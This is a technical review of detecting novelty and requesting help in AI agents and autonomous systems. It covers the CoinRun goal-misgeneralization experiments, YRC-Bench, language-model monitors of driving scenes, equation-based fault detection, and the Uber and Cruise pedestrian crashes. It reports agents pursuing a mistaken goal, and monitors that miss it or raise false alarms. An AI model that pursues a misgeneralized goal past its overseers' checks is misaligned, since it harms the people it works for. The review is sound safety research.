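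Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector that trains a network to map familiar inputs into the smallest possible sphere. It scores each new input by its distance from the centre. One version used the raw game images and barely outperformed the five uncertainty measures. The other used the agent's own representation, taken from its second-to-last layer, and did clearly better. This version triggered requests for help throughout the level, but they found no correlation between the requests and the appearance of the coin.

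Neither version of Deep SVDD beat asking at random, with the same probability at every step. Random asking did about as well as Deep SVDD and significantly better than the uncertainty measures. Trinh and colleagues suspect random asking worked because some requests came early, before the agent had missed the coin. The better version of Deep SVDD may have succeeded for the same reason, in which case its score is no evidence that it detected anything.

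The Center for Human-Compatible AI (2024), a research institute at Berkeley, summarised the answer to the paper's question as "mostly yes", with "substantial weaknesses" in the current methods. That is a fair summary of the results on asking for help, but it would be too generous about novelty detection, since an agent with no detector did just as well.

### What the image contained and the agent's features lacked

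To find out how much improvement was possible, Trinh and colleagues trained two comparison policies directly on the test levels. At each step, a policy chose between the agent's action and the expert's, and it learned from the resulting rewards. Like Li and colleagues' oracle, these policies had an advantage no real system would have, but they give an idea of what information each input contains.

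Both policies did far better than every other method, but they asked in different places.

| Input to the policy | Asks with the coin present | Asks with the coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw game image | 11.4% of the time | 0% |
| The agent's representation | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The policy that received the raw image had clearly learned to respond to the coin. The policy that received the agent's representation tended to ask for help near ledges, where the expert could decide whether to jump or keep walking. The coin was often on a ledge, so this worked well even without information about the coin. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's representation doesn't capture the coin's existence.

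The evidence for this is good but indirect. The second policy asked roughly twice as often without the coin as with it. If it had no information about the coin, it should have asked roughly equally often in both situations, unless they also differed in some other way. Ledges don't obviously explain the difference, since coins were often on them. Training a classifier to detect the coin from the agent's representation would be a more direct test, but Trinh and colleagues don't report one.

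The coin may also be encoded in an earlier layer. *Understanding RL Vision* (2020) examined an agent trained on a slightly different version of CoinRun and found a coin feature in the third of its five convolutional layers, which process the image. Features in later layers mixed several objects and were hard to interpret. The agent's estimate of its chance of finishing the level once rose from 95 to 98 per cent because the network mistook a yellow-brown background shape next to a wall for a coin.

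In the agent that Langosco and colleagues trained, a similar estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere. They averaged the estimate over 950 images with and without a coin, and the coin made no discernible difference. So the network may detect the coin early on and then discard most of that information. A detector connected to a middle layer might have found the coin, but Trinh and colleagues used only the second-to-last layer.

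### A detector with its own representation

The policy trained on raw images supports the reply that a separate detector can have its own representation. The image contained the information needed to ask at the right moment, and an alarm that relied on the agent's representation would have had little or none of that information.

However, Deep SVDD barely helped, even though it also received the raw images and built its own representation from them. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the coin takes up too few pixels compared with the background, ground and monsters. This is the drowning effect that Reiss and colleagues described. A 64-by-64 colour image consists of 12,288 numbers. If a misplaced coin shifts 30 of them by 2 standard deviations each, then in the model that Reiss and colleagues used, the squared distance from the centre grows by 120. The random variation in that distance is about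 157, so the AUROC is only about 0.7.

Deep SVDD learns which features to use, so it can do more than add up pixels. But it learns them only from familiar images, by mapping those images close together, and this training does not specifically favor features that track the coin. Coins and level interiors both appeared in training, and only their combination was new.

Unlike Deep SVDD, the comparison policy was rewarded for reaching the coin in levels where the coin had moved. In terms of the three degrees of understanding, the image made encoding possible for both systems, but only the policy had a source of relevance. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the reward, because the policy also trained on examples of the novelty, which might have helped even without the reward.

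Designers can make the coin's position matter to the agent by varying it in training. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of levels greatly reduced the failure. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) placed coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent of the level in training, and the agent learned to collect coins anywhere in the level.

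A more automated approach selects training levels by regret, the gap between the agent's reward and the best achievable reward. In simple grid worlds, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found this more robust than choosing levels at random. But it can only help if the possible levels include some where the intended goal and the wrong one call for different behavior. All three remedies therefore depend on someone having allowed for the relevant change.

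### Other tasks and a later experiment

In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) introduced YRC-Bench (short for "yield and request control"), a benchmark that tests how well an agent decides when to hand control to an expert and when to take it back. They reported results on 19 tasks: three grid mazes, 11 video games and five tasks for a simulated robot arm. Each use of the expert reduced the agent's score.

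None of the 23 methods compared was the best on more than three tasks. Asking at random, at a rate chosen in advance, beat more sophisticated methods on several tasks. Uncertainty measures based on the agent's output significantly outperformed Deep SVDD on 10 of the 19 tasks. CoinRun was one of the games, but there the agent moved from easy levels to hard ones, so the benchmark doesn't repeat the moved-coin experiment.

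Danesh and colleagues also trained comparison policies on the test conditions. On 15 of the 19 tasks, policies that received the raw observations did better than those that received only the agent's internal features or outputs. The difference was small in the grid mazes, where the observations are already simple symbolic descriptions. So the first finding from CoinRun seems to hold fairly widely: an agent trained only to do a task tends not to keep the information needed to decide when to ask for help.

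On three tasks, the simple methods came close to the comparison policies. One was LavaGap, a maze in which touching lava is fatal. Danesh and colleagues think this danger helped separate confident moves from uncertain ones. The lava was there in training too, so the agent had already learned that it mattered.

Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes a 2026 follow-up to the CoinRun study by Czempin and colleagues. This time, when the agent asked for help, the expert took over for the rest of the level. The two best methods were asking when the agent's highest action probability was low and asking with a fixed probability at every time step. Deep SVDD and another sophisticated detector did no better than randomly deciding at the start of each level whether to ask.

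The probability measure likely did better than in 2024 because asking for help late was more useful. An expert who took over at the wall could go back for the coin. In the 2024 experiment, the agent regained control after one step and could turn round again.

Asking with a fixed probability at each step works like a timer. At 1 per cent per step, an agent that finishes a level in 50 steps has a 39 per cent chance of having asked, while one still playing after 500 steps has almost certainly asked. Plaut points out that this works only because going to the wall is harmless in CoinRun. If the agent's mistaken goal were destructive, it could do the damage long before it asked.

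### From a game agent to larger systems

The CoinRun agent is a poor model of how a large pretrained system encodes images. It learned from only one game, in which the coin was always in the same kind of place. *Understanding RL Vision* proposes that networks tend to develop interpretable features only for the aspects of their training data that vary enough. An encoder trained on a large share of the web's images has processed coins in many kinds of places, so it is much less likely to fail to register one in the middle of a level.

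But a system can encode an object and still fail to act on it. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied an agent trained to find cheese that was always near the top-right corner of a maze. About halfway through the network, 11 of its 128 channels tracked the cheese's location. Changing one of the 32,768 activations at that stage often sent the agent somewhere else. Yet in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it failed to go to the cheese about 29 per cent of the time. The distance to the cheese helped to predict whether it went there.

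The robot-arm tasks in YRC-Bench test pretraining more directly, because the robot's control system, CLIPort, builds on the pretrained encoder CLIP. In one packing task, the best ordinary method for requesting help scored 0.73, while even the worst comparison policy scored 0.83. The gaps were larger on the other four tasks. Pretrained features didn't produce well-timed requests by themselves, although a better method might have made more use of them.

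Plaut gives the example of a coffee-making robot trained only on uncluttered counters. If a vase appears on the counter, the robot can't tell from this training whether breaking it would be good, bad or neutral. A robot built on a large pretrained model would probably have learned in pretraining that people dislike having their vases broken. For the safety proposal to work, that knowledge would also have to affect the signal that makes the robot stop and ask.

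## Familiar parts in unfamiliar arrangements: traffic lights on a truck and changed machine dynamics

The moved coin in CoinRun was a familiar object in an unfamiliar place, and real cars face the same problem. Some Teslas following a truck that carried switched-off traffic lights have displayed a stream of lights passing through the car. Other Teslas have braked suddenly for a picture of a stop sign on a billboard. Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, call such scenes semantic anomalies, in which every part is familiar but the arrangement is unusual and misleading. Similarly, when a machine is failing, each sensor reading can stay within its usual range while the readings no longer follow one another in the usual way.

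### Why correct recognition raises no alarm

The object detectors in these cars arguably made no mistake, since the truck was carrying traffic lights and the billboard did show a stop sign. The error came a step later, when the driving software applied a traffic rule to something that wasn't directing traffic. A monitor that checks for uncertainty about each object therefore finds none. Elhafsi and colleagues point out that even a vision system with perfect estimates of its own uncertainty could report the sign on the billboard without treating it as novel.

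Suppose the software summarises each scene as a list of objects. A truck waiting at a working traffic light and a truck carrying an unlit one both become "truck, traffic light". Every entry is correct, but the list omits how the objects are related, so any monitor that receives only this list gives both scenes the same score, as premise 2 implies.

Scoring each object separately helps when a new object stands beside a familiar one, but it makes traffic lights on a truck harder to recognize as unusual, because a box drawn tightly around the lights cuts out most of the truck. Training doesn't help much either, because common driving datasets don't distinguish working lights from ones that drivers should ignore, so training on them doesn't reward a network for encoding the difference.

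### A language model that reads the scene

People find these scenes easy because they know that trucks carry cargo and billboards carry pictures. Elhafsi and colleagues expected a language model to have learned much of this from its training text. They tested one in CARLA, a driving simulator, on 69 short drives. Twenty were ordinary drives past stop signs or traffic lights. In 34, the car passed a stop sign on a billboard or poster, or a truck carrying a traffic light. In the other 15, something out of place, such as an elephant or an aeroplane, was in the next lane. The anomalies made the simulated car stop in dangerous places, such as the middle of an intersection.

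The monitor turned the camera image into text twice a second. An object detector searched the image for matches to a prepared list of phrases, which paired objects with settings such as "near the road". The monitor put the matching phrases into a prompt for text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022. For each object, the model answered whether the object was common on the road, whether it could influence the car, whether the car could drive safely near it and whether it could cause an unsafe manoeuvre. The model then classified the whole scene as normal or anomalous.

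Elhafsi and colleagues compared this monitor with two standard detectors: SCOD, which estimates the uncertainty in the output of the car's object detector, and one that measures the Mahalanobis distance from ordinary drives. They also ran the opposite test, in which the monitors had to detect when the car's object detector mislabelled or misplaced something on an ordinary drive.

| Monitor | Semantic anomalies caught | False alarms | Perception errors caught | False alarms |
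|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 92% | 22% | 9% | 42% |
| SCOD | 30% | 7% | 80% | 46% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 48% | 21% | 39% | 55% |

The language model raised more false alarms than SCOD in the first test, which accounts for some of its lead. But the Mahalanobis distance raised about as many false alarms as the language model and caught only half as many anomalies. On ordinary drives past traffic lights, the language model raised false alarms in 46 per cent of its observations, so a car that stopped at every alarm would be a hazard.

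The scoring was also generous, because a single alarm at any time while an anomaly was in view counted as catching it, whereas false alarms were counted per observation. On the drives with anomalies, the language model's false-alarm rate was 12 per cent. Random alarms at that rate would catch 72 per cent of anomalies that stayed in view for five seconds (ten observations).

When Elhafsi and colleagues replaced the object detector's descriptions with perfect ones from the simulator, the language model caught all 50 anomalies, and its overall false-alarm rate fell to 8 per cent. This result is harder to explain by luck, because the false-alarm rate on the drives with anomalies was only 5 per cent, and random alarms at that rate would catch 40 per cent of anomalies in view for five seconds. So most of the original errors came from the descriptions, and the model usually judged correctly when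 the description was right.

But producing a perfect description is already much of the task of detecting the anomaly. Elhafsi and colleagues note that the model treats "truck carrying a traffic light" as an anomaly and "traffic light" as commonplace. The description had to include the fact that the truck was carrying the light before the model could judge whether it mattered.

The designers also helped the model judge relevance by including a worked example in the prompt, in which a pedestrian carries a bright green balloon that the car might mistake for a green light. The example closely resembled the anomalies in the test, and the model's answers often followed its reasoning closely. Without examples, the model's answers were more creative but less relevant and less reliable. Its verdicts were also unstable. It once judged a stop sign on a billboard normal because a car "should be able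 to recognize and obey stop signs", but reversed that verdict when the objects were listed in a different order.

### What the language model could not catch

The opposite test shows that this kind of understanding can miss the car's own detection errors. The language model did worse than chance, raising an alarm for 9 per cent of the errors and 42 per cent of the correct detections. It had no access to the car's detections or to how confident they were, so if the car's software mistook one thing for another on an ordinary street, the description was still of an ordinary street.

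SCOD caught 80 per cent of the errors without any knowledge of roads, because a mistaken detection often leaves signs of uncertainty in the network that made it. Its false-alarm rate of 46 per cent is too high for practical use, but it was the only one of the three methods that beat guessing. Knowledge of the world helps when the system identifies the parts correctly but their arrangement is misleading. If the system has misidentified a part, a statistical signal that takes little compute can help. Elhafsi and colleagues recommend combining the two, which seems sensible, though the combined system would also produce false alarms from both.

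Neither test measured whether the alarms predicted failure. Elhafsi and colleagues examined this with CLIPort, the robot-arm system built on CLIP. The arm had to put coloured blocks into bowls while another object lay on the table. In half of these runs, that object resembled a block or bowl. For example, a spatula with a square purple head lay beside purple blocks. The language model flagged 86 per cent of the lookalikes and 16 per cent of the other objects, in good agreement with human judgement.

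However, in the runs with lookalikes, it flagged 83 per cent of the failures and 90 per cent of the successes. The alarms matched what people thought might confuse the arm but didn't predict when it would fail. The arm also failed in about 30 per cent of runs with no extra object, often by reaching for an empty part of the table. A monitor needs to detect what affects the particular system it is monitoring, and general knowledge of the world doesn't include that.

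### Faster monitors, and ones that judge the action

Later researchers have replaced the old language model and used real scenes instead of simulated ones. Loukas, Bassir and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*, collected 12 publicly documented scenes where self-driving systems had failed. The scenes include a maintenance truck carrying inactive traffic lights, a car covered in a picture of cyclists, and lines of road salt that look like lane markings.

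This makes the scenes more realistic, but not the detection. Loukas and colleagues gave the object detector a list of phrases written for these scenes, including "maintenance truck carrying portable traffic lights". Someone who can write that phrase already knows about the anomaly. Such a test can show whether a language model reacts sensibly to a hazard on the list, but it reveals little about unknown unknowns.

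Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, remove the need for such a list, but they have usually been too slow for a car. Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, started with a model that took about 25 seconds per frame, during which a car at motorway speed (30 metres per second) travels 750 metres. They stored the model's weights at lower precision, sped up its attention computation and limited its answer to a word or so. This cut the time to about half a second, in which the car travels 15 metres. The model runs beside the driving software and hands control to a fail-safe system when it finds an anomaly.

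Greater speed made detection less accurate. On still images, where the task was to find damaged roads, one of the low-precision formats did reasonably well compared with the alternatives. It still caught only 47 per cent of anomalies, though 83 per cent of its alarms were correct. On video, it caught only 10.6 per cent of anomalies.

Runwal and colleagues also trained a detector that works on pixels, and it separated clean roads from damaged ones almost perfectly. They treat this score with caution because the two sets of pictures came from different cameras and places, so the detector had probably learned to tell the cameras apart.

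All these monitors assess the scene, but a truck full of traffic lights is harmless if the car ignores them. *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks what the car does. A vision-language model receives a short video that stops 2.5 seconds before the end of the clip, and selects whether the car should continue, slow down, stop or wait. The monitor then compares this answer with the car's actual movement. In one clip, the model correctly classified a stop sign painted on a billboard over a motorway as requiring no action. The car braked from about 45 miles per hour to a standstill, so the monitor flagged it.

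Adejumo and colleagues tested the method on 235 computer-generated clips, 110 of which showed the car doing the wrong thing. The monitor caught 77.3 per cent of these, compared with 53.6 per cent when the same model judged the video in a single step. False alarms rose from 9 to 15 among the 125 normal clips.

In a variant where people had marked the moment of decision in each clip, the monitor caught 65 of 70 needless reactions, such as braking for a billboard, but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard, such as a fire hose full of water lying across the lane. The prompt had told the model to distinguish physical hazards from pictures of them, which may explain part of the difference. Again, the designers had named the distinction that mattered for one kind of anomaly, and the model did much worse on the other kind, for which they had named none.

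The variant also took a median of 46.9 seconds per clip on a data-centre chip. The method compares the expected action with the actual one, so it can raise an alarm only once the car has begun to act. It is therefore better suited to reviewing recorded drives than to triggering a request for help in time.

### The same readings in a different order

A machine's readings can contain a semantic anomaly of their own. Take a sensor that reports how far some part is from its proper position. In normal operation, each reading *x* depends on the one before it:

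*x*(*t* + 1) = 0.9 *x*(*t*) + noise,

where the noise is normally distributed with a variance of 1. If the part is off by 2, the next reading will be around 1.8, so the part drifts back slowly. Now suppose a fault changes the rule to

*x*(*t* + 1) = −0.9 *x*(*t*) + noise.

A part that is off by 2 in one direction will next be off by about 1.8 in the other.

The variance *V* of the readings satisfies *V* = 0.81*V* + 1 both before and after the fault, because squaring removes the minus sign. So *V* is 1/0.19, or about 5.26, in both cases. The readings are also normally distributed with mean zero in both cases, so a single reading has the same distribution before and after the fault. Any detector that scores single readings therefore has an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

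A detector that predicts the next reading does much better. The old rule predicts 0.9*x*, but the faulty machine produces −0.9*x* plus noise, so the error is −1.8*x* plus noise. The error's variance is 3.24 × 5.26 + 1, or about 18, compared with 1 before the fault. The size of a single error gives an AUROC of 0.85, and using several consecutive errors raises it further.

*Detection of Unknown Unknowns in Autonomous Systems* (Banerjee and Gupta, 2026) argues that unknown unknowns typically take this form. It defines an unknown unknown as something that changes the system's underlying dynamics without changing the distribution of its data. Most detectors for sensor data rely on a shift in distribution, so they should miss it.

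Whether the example contains a shift depends on what the detector takes as input. Neighbouring readings have a correlation of 0.9 before the fault and −0.9 after it, so the distribution of pairs shifts. Even the plain Mahalanobis distance, which fails completely on single readings, works on pairs because they include the relation between readings. The average squared distance is 2 for familiar pairs and about 19 for faulty ones.

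Looking at pairs of values isn't always enough, though. If every third value in a series of random +1s and −1s is replaced by the product of the two before it, each pair is still distributed as before, and only groups of three reveal the change. Enlarging the groups further brings back the drowning effect, so somebody has to decide which relations to look at.

### Recovering the equations

Banerjee and Gupta look for changes in the equations that govern the system. Their method builds on sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics. *An Introduction to Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics for Engineering Applications* (Li, Larrañaga and colleagues, 2026) describes this technique as a way to recover readable equations from comparatively little data. The engineer starts with a library of candidate terms. For three measured quantities and terms up to second order, the library has ten entries: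 a constant, the three quantities, their squares and their three pairwise products. The method then expresses each quantity's rate of change as a weighted sum of these terms, with most weights set to zero.

A Paper Notes summary of *Detection of Unknown Unknowns in Autonomous Systems* gives the remaining steps. The method recovers the weights from many short windows of normal data, and a neural network refines them because weights recovered from noisy readings vary a lot. Each window's weights then get a conformance score, their average inner product with the weights from normal windows. An inner product is the sum of the products of matching weights. In the example with one weight, a normal window scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and a faulty one scores −0.81.

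The method sets the limits from further normal windows, so that a new normal window falls inside them with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. It requires no examples of faults. Under its assumptions, the method guarantees a limit on the rate of false alarms, but not how many faults it will catch.

The inner product can also miss a fault. If the normal weights are 3 and 4, a normal window scores 3 × 3 + 4 × 4 = 25. A fault that changes the weights to 7 and 1 scores 3 × 7 + 4 × 1, which is also 25, even though the recovered equations contain the change.

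Banerjee and Gupta built eight benchmarks to test the method. The training data include ordinary anomalies that shift the distribution but no unknown unknowns, and the test data include both. According to the summary, six are simulated, two each for a drone, an F8 aircraft and an automated insulin pump. The other two use real recordings, one of blocked tubes in a Medtronic drug-delivery system and one of epileptic seizures.

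The new method had the best F1 score on all eight. F1 combines the share of faults caught with the share of alarms that are correct, up to a maximum of 100. The method scored 96.5 on one drone benchmark, where the best competitor scored 36.0, and 91.5 against 13.8 on one for the insulin pump. The lead was much smaller on an aircraft benchmark called F8Stuck, at 92.0 to 80.3, so a method that doesn't recover equations could find many of these faults too. The new method scored lower on the real recordings, with 70.0 for the blocked tubes and 69.0 for the seizures, compared with 57.9 and 33.1 for the best competitors.

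Part of the gap comes from stricter scoring. Researchers in this field often use point adjustment, which counts a whole fault as detected if the method flags any moment of it. Some also tune their thresholds on the test data. Banerjee and Gupta found that with both practices, an untrained rule could match or beat the trained detectors. The rule compares simple statistics of each window, such as its mean and spread, with those of a normal window. Without these practices, the existing detectors did much worse on the new benchmarks. Elhafsi and colleagues used a milder form of point adjustment when they counted a whole appearance of an anomaly as one detection.

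The benchmarks support a narrower conclusion than the title suggests. A fault can shift the distribution whether or not anyone foresaw it. A new kind of vehicle can be an unknown unknown and look like nothing in the training data, but engineers have long known that control surfaces can jam. The benchmarks' creators obviously had these faults in mind, although the detectors had no examples of them. They also assumed that a few terms from a chosen library can describe normal operation, which is reasonable for an aircraft but wouldn't help with a street scene.

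Other methods look for changed relations without using explicit equations. Rabanser and Januschowski (2022), in *Intrinsic Anomaly Detection for Multi-Variate Time Series*, define an "intrinsic anomaly" as a change in how a system's internal state depends on its surroundings. For example, an engine that runs hot on a steep climb is behaving normally, but one that runs equally hot going downhill may be failing. Their most promising method learns a representation of the data without labels. *Model-Free Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Framework in Multivariate Time-Series of Industrial Dynamical Systems* (2024) sets a similar task using the Lorenz system, a standard chaotic system of three equations. The parameters change so little that the raw readings are hard to tell apart, and the detector receives only two of the three quantities.

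### A crane with a weak motor

An experiment with a real machine allows a direct comparison between predicting motion and using a language model. In *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)*, Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues (2026) recorded 240 runs of a robotic crane with human operators. Eighty runs were normal. In 120, one of the three motors ran at 75, 50 or 25 per cent of its normal speed or stopped, and in the other 40 something struck the load or its cable.

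Their system, AWARE, learned in a simulator with varying motor strength. One part estimates the crane's physical properties from its recent movements, and the other predicts the next movement. AWARE raises an alarm if either the estimate or the prediction error differs too much from its values in a few normal runs. The table gives the average precision, which measures how well a detector catches faults without false alarms across all thresholds.

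| Method | Precise motion tracking | Cameras only |
|---|---|---|
| AWARE | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Prediction errors of a physics simulator | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Language-model embeddings | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Mahalanobis distance of single readings | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Random signal | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The Mahalanobis distance did poorly for much the same reason as in the two-series example, since a slow motor still puts the crane in ordinary positions. A vision-language model that only had to look for collisions, and whose prompt named them, reached 0.37.

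Beddow and colleagues conclude that for robots, accurate knowledge of how things move matters more than broad knowledge of what they are. That holds for these faults, but the comparison doesn't show that language models can't reason about motion. The method in the third row uses a small language model only to turn a text description of the crane's state into an embedding, without having it explain or predict anything, and then measures the embedding's Mahalanobis distance from normal ones.

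In terms of the three degrees of understanding, detecting the crane's faults required prediction, but of a very narrow kind. AWARE can't tell a port from a building site. It also didn't need a description of every fault. Its designers had allowed for motors varying in strength, and its estimates of that strength were most useful for the milder motor faults. They hadn't modelled the collisions, which AWARE caught mainly because the load stopped moving as predicted. A good model of normal behaviour can therefore reveal a fault it doesn't represent, provided the fault disturbs something the model predicts. This is a version of the familiarity hypothesis for motion, and it gives the safety proposal some of its best support so far.

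The same sensitivity can cause false alarms when the change is harmless. Beddow and colleagues warn that this might happen when a mobile robot moves onto different ground, because its normal runs no longer describe how it should move. They suggest updating the normal runs from time to time, or keeping separate ones for the machine and its surroundings. Frequent updates could lead the system to accept a motor that is slowly wearing out, and keeping separate runs requires a designer to decide which changes belong to the machine and which to its surroundings.

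## Two driverless-car collisions

Driverless cars hit pedestrians in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 and in San Francisco in 2023, and investigators have reconstructed both collisions to within fractions of a second. Each car's sensors detected the pedestrian well before the impact, so the cases show what can go wrong after detection.

### Tempe: an unknown object, assumed to be standing still

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph, with an operator behind the wheel to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the labels and predictions in this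 order.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
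| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

"Other" meant an unknown object. The software never labelled her a pedestrian.

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and a goal typical of its label, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using the positions from before the change. An object labeled "other" also had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's way.

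The car detected something unfamiliar 5.2 seconds before the impact, but labeling it "unknown" didn't help, because in practice the software treated unknown objects as stationary. That is about the least cautious assumption to make about an object beside the car's lane.

The car had time to stop. It was 243 feet from the point of impact with 3.9 seconds to go, and stopping from that speed takes roughly 140 feet within the system's limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake. Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019). This is Uber's own estimate, made with knowledge of the crash.

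Of the three degrees of understanding, prediction is the one that clearly failed. The sensors detected her position throughout, and predicting her path required only extending a straight line through her recent positions. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers almost two traffic lanes in 5.6 seconds, and the line would have put her in the car's lane. The calculation is the same whether the moving object is a person, a bicycle or something unfamiliar. After the crash, Uber addressed this failure of prediction by changing the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changes.

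The correct label might not have been enough, either. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. To predict that one would cross, it had to rely on the person's observed movement, which it could do only while it kept detecting the person and labelling them a pedestrian.

The safety proposal recommends that a car slow for anything it labels "other", which would probably have saved Herzberg's life here. But this rule would cause many false alarms. If an unknown object might move in any direction at walking pace, a car five seconds away has to slow for almost everything within two lanes of its path. Keeping the tracking history makes the caution practical, because the car then has to slow only for objects that are heading towards it.

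Uber's engineers had worried about false alarms too, so when the software found that it needed emergency braking, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when that second began. In this crash, suppression lasted from 1.2 seconds to 0.2 seconds before the impact. The alert sounded only when suppression ended, and the software then planned a gradual slowdown, because it was not designed to brake hard just to soften a collision it could no longer avoid. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

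The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause. She had been streaming a television show on her phone, and an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, including its failure to guard against operators losing attention. Under Uber's design, the operator had to notice the problem by herself before she could help.

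The car also had a second detector, Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking, which Uber had switched off while its own system was driving. The NTSB found that this removed a layer of safety, and Uber later made both Volvo features available during tests. This setup supports the reply that a separate detector can have its own representation, since an independent braking system wouldn't have lost track of Herzberg just because Uber's software kept relabelling her.

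### San Francisco: a frontal collision recorded as a side impact

The second car belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and had nobody inside. On 2 October 2023 it was crossing an intersection beside a Nissan with a human driver when the Nissan hit a woman in the crosswalk ahead and threw her into the Cruise car's lane. The engineering firm Exponent analysed the event for a review that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, combined Exponent's timelines with those of the accompanying legal report. The times below are measured from the moment the Cruise car hit the woman.

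The car had tracked the woman for more than half a minute and correctly labelled her a pedestrian. By 4.8 seconds before the car hit her, its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them. But the software used those paths only to check whether either would get in the car's way, not whether they might hit each other. The Nissan struck her 2.9 seconds before the car did. Over the next two seconds, the software began to lose track of her and labelled her only intermittently as she tumbled over the Nissan.

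The pedestrian landed in the car's lane 0.78 seconds before impact. The car sent braking and steering commands 0.25 seconds before impact because it had detected that the space ahead was occupied. It hit her at 18.6 mph. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) states that the car "braked aggressively", but it had slowed by only half a mile per hour before contact.

Exponent concluded that the collision may not have been avoidable even if the car had reacted to the Nissan hitting the woman. Its own stopping calculation suggests otherwise, since the car would have avoided her if it had started braking at least 0.78 seconds before reaching her, and the Nissan had hit her more than two seconds before that point. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, argues that a pedestrian being struck a few feet away should have been a warning in itself. Exponent has better support for its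 claim that a reasonable human driver with normal reaction times would probably have hit her too.

What the car did after the impact matters more for this argument. Its wheel ran over her, and it stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later it set off again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph before coming to rest 8.8 seconds after the impact. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which suspended Cruise's driverless permit that month, said the manoeuvre "increased the risk of, and may have caused, further injury".

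Cruise's software chose its response to a collision partly by whether the car had been hit at the front, rear, left or right. After a frontal collision with a pedestrian, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed put. But the software took the location of the impact from its tracking data. The woman was lying so close to the bumper that the lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, could detect only her raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software recorded a side impact, which it treated as less severe, so the car pulled over.

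This is a real example of premise 2. A person under the front bumper and a person struck by the side of the car are very different situations, but the information that reached the collision software did not distinguish them, so it responded to both in the same way. The software put an unforeseen situation in a familiar category, as happened with the leaf in the insect survey.

Cruise's car handled uncertainty about *what* it had hit better than Uber's did. Its collision software treated every unclassified object as a vulnerable person, so Exponent ruled out the intermittent labelling as a cause of the dragging. This cautious rule worked as intended, but it didn't help because the software was wrong about *where* the object was, and no rule covered that error. A mislabelled lane edge in the car's map also contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to stop,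 but the map error led the software to treat the location as unacceptable.

So the main failure after the impact was in encoding, although the car as a whole still had the information. A side camera showed the woman's legs and feet from the collision until the car came to rest, and the software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. Before the impact, the failure was in prediction. The software had already predicted two paths that crossed, but it did not work out what would happen when they did. It is harder to say whether relevance failed separately. Software that gave any weight to a pedestrian vanishing right beside the car would presumably have kept the car still, a point Koopman emphasizes.

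A simple form of anomaly detection finally stopped the car. Her body resisted the car's motion, and one wheel turned differently from the others. After 5.8 seconds the mismatch was large enough for the software to register a fault in the vehicle and stop it, but by then the car had been dragging her for about four seconds. Without that detection, it might have continued for up to 100 feet. Like the crane that detected collisions nobody had modelled, the car could detect that something was wrong without representing what it was.

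Cruise recalled the software on all 950 of its driverless systems and reported that, with the update, the car would have remained stationary. The update fixes a hazard that engineers now know about.

### What a single crash can show

An investigation of one crash can show how a failure happens. All 950 Cruise systems had the same flaw in their collision software, and they would have had it even if the woman had never been hit. But we can't learn from one crash how often such flaws cause injuries.

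Cruise described the crash as the first pedestrian injury in over five million miles. One event in five million miles is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate of about 0.005 to 1.1 per million miles. The rate for human drivers is well inside that range, at about 0.34 pedestrian-injury crashes per million miles by the benchmark Waymo uses for its own cities, so Cruise's cars could have been much safer than human drivers or about three times as dangerous. The true count may also be higher than one, because the federal regulator, NHTSA, opened its investigation after reports of two crashes involving pedestrians.

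The best evidence on crash rates comes from Waymo, Google's sister company, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares its number of crashes with the number human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
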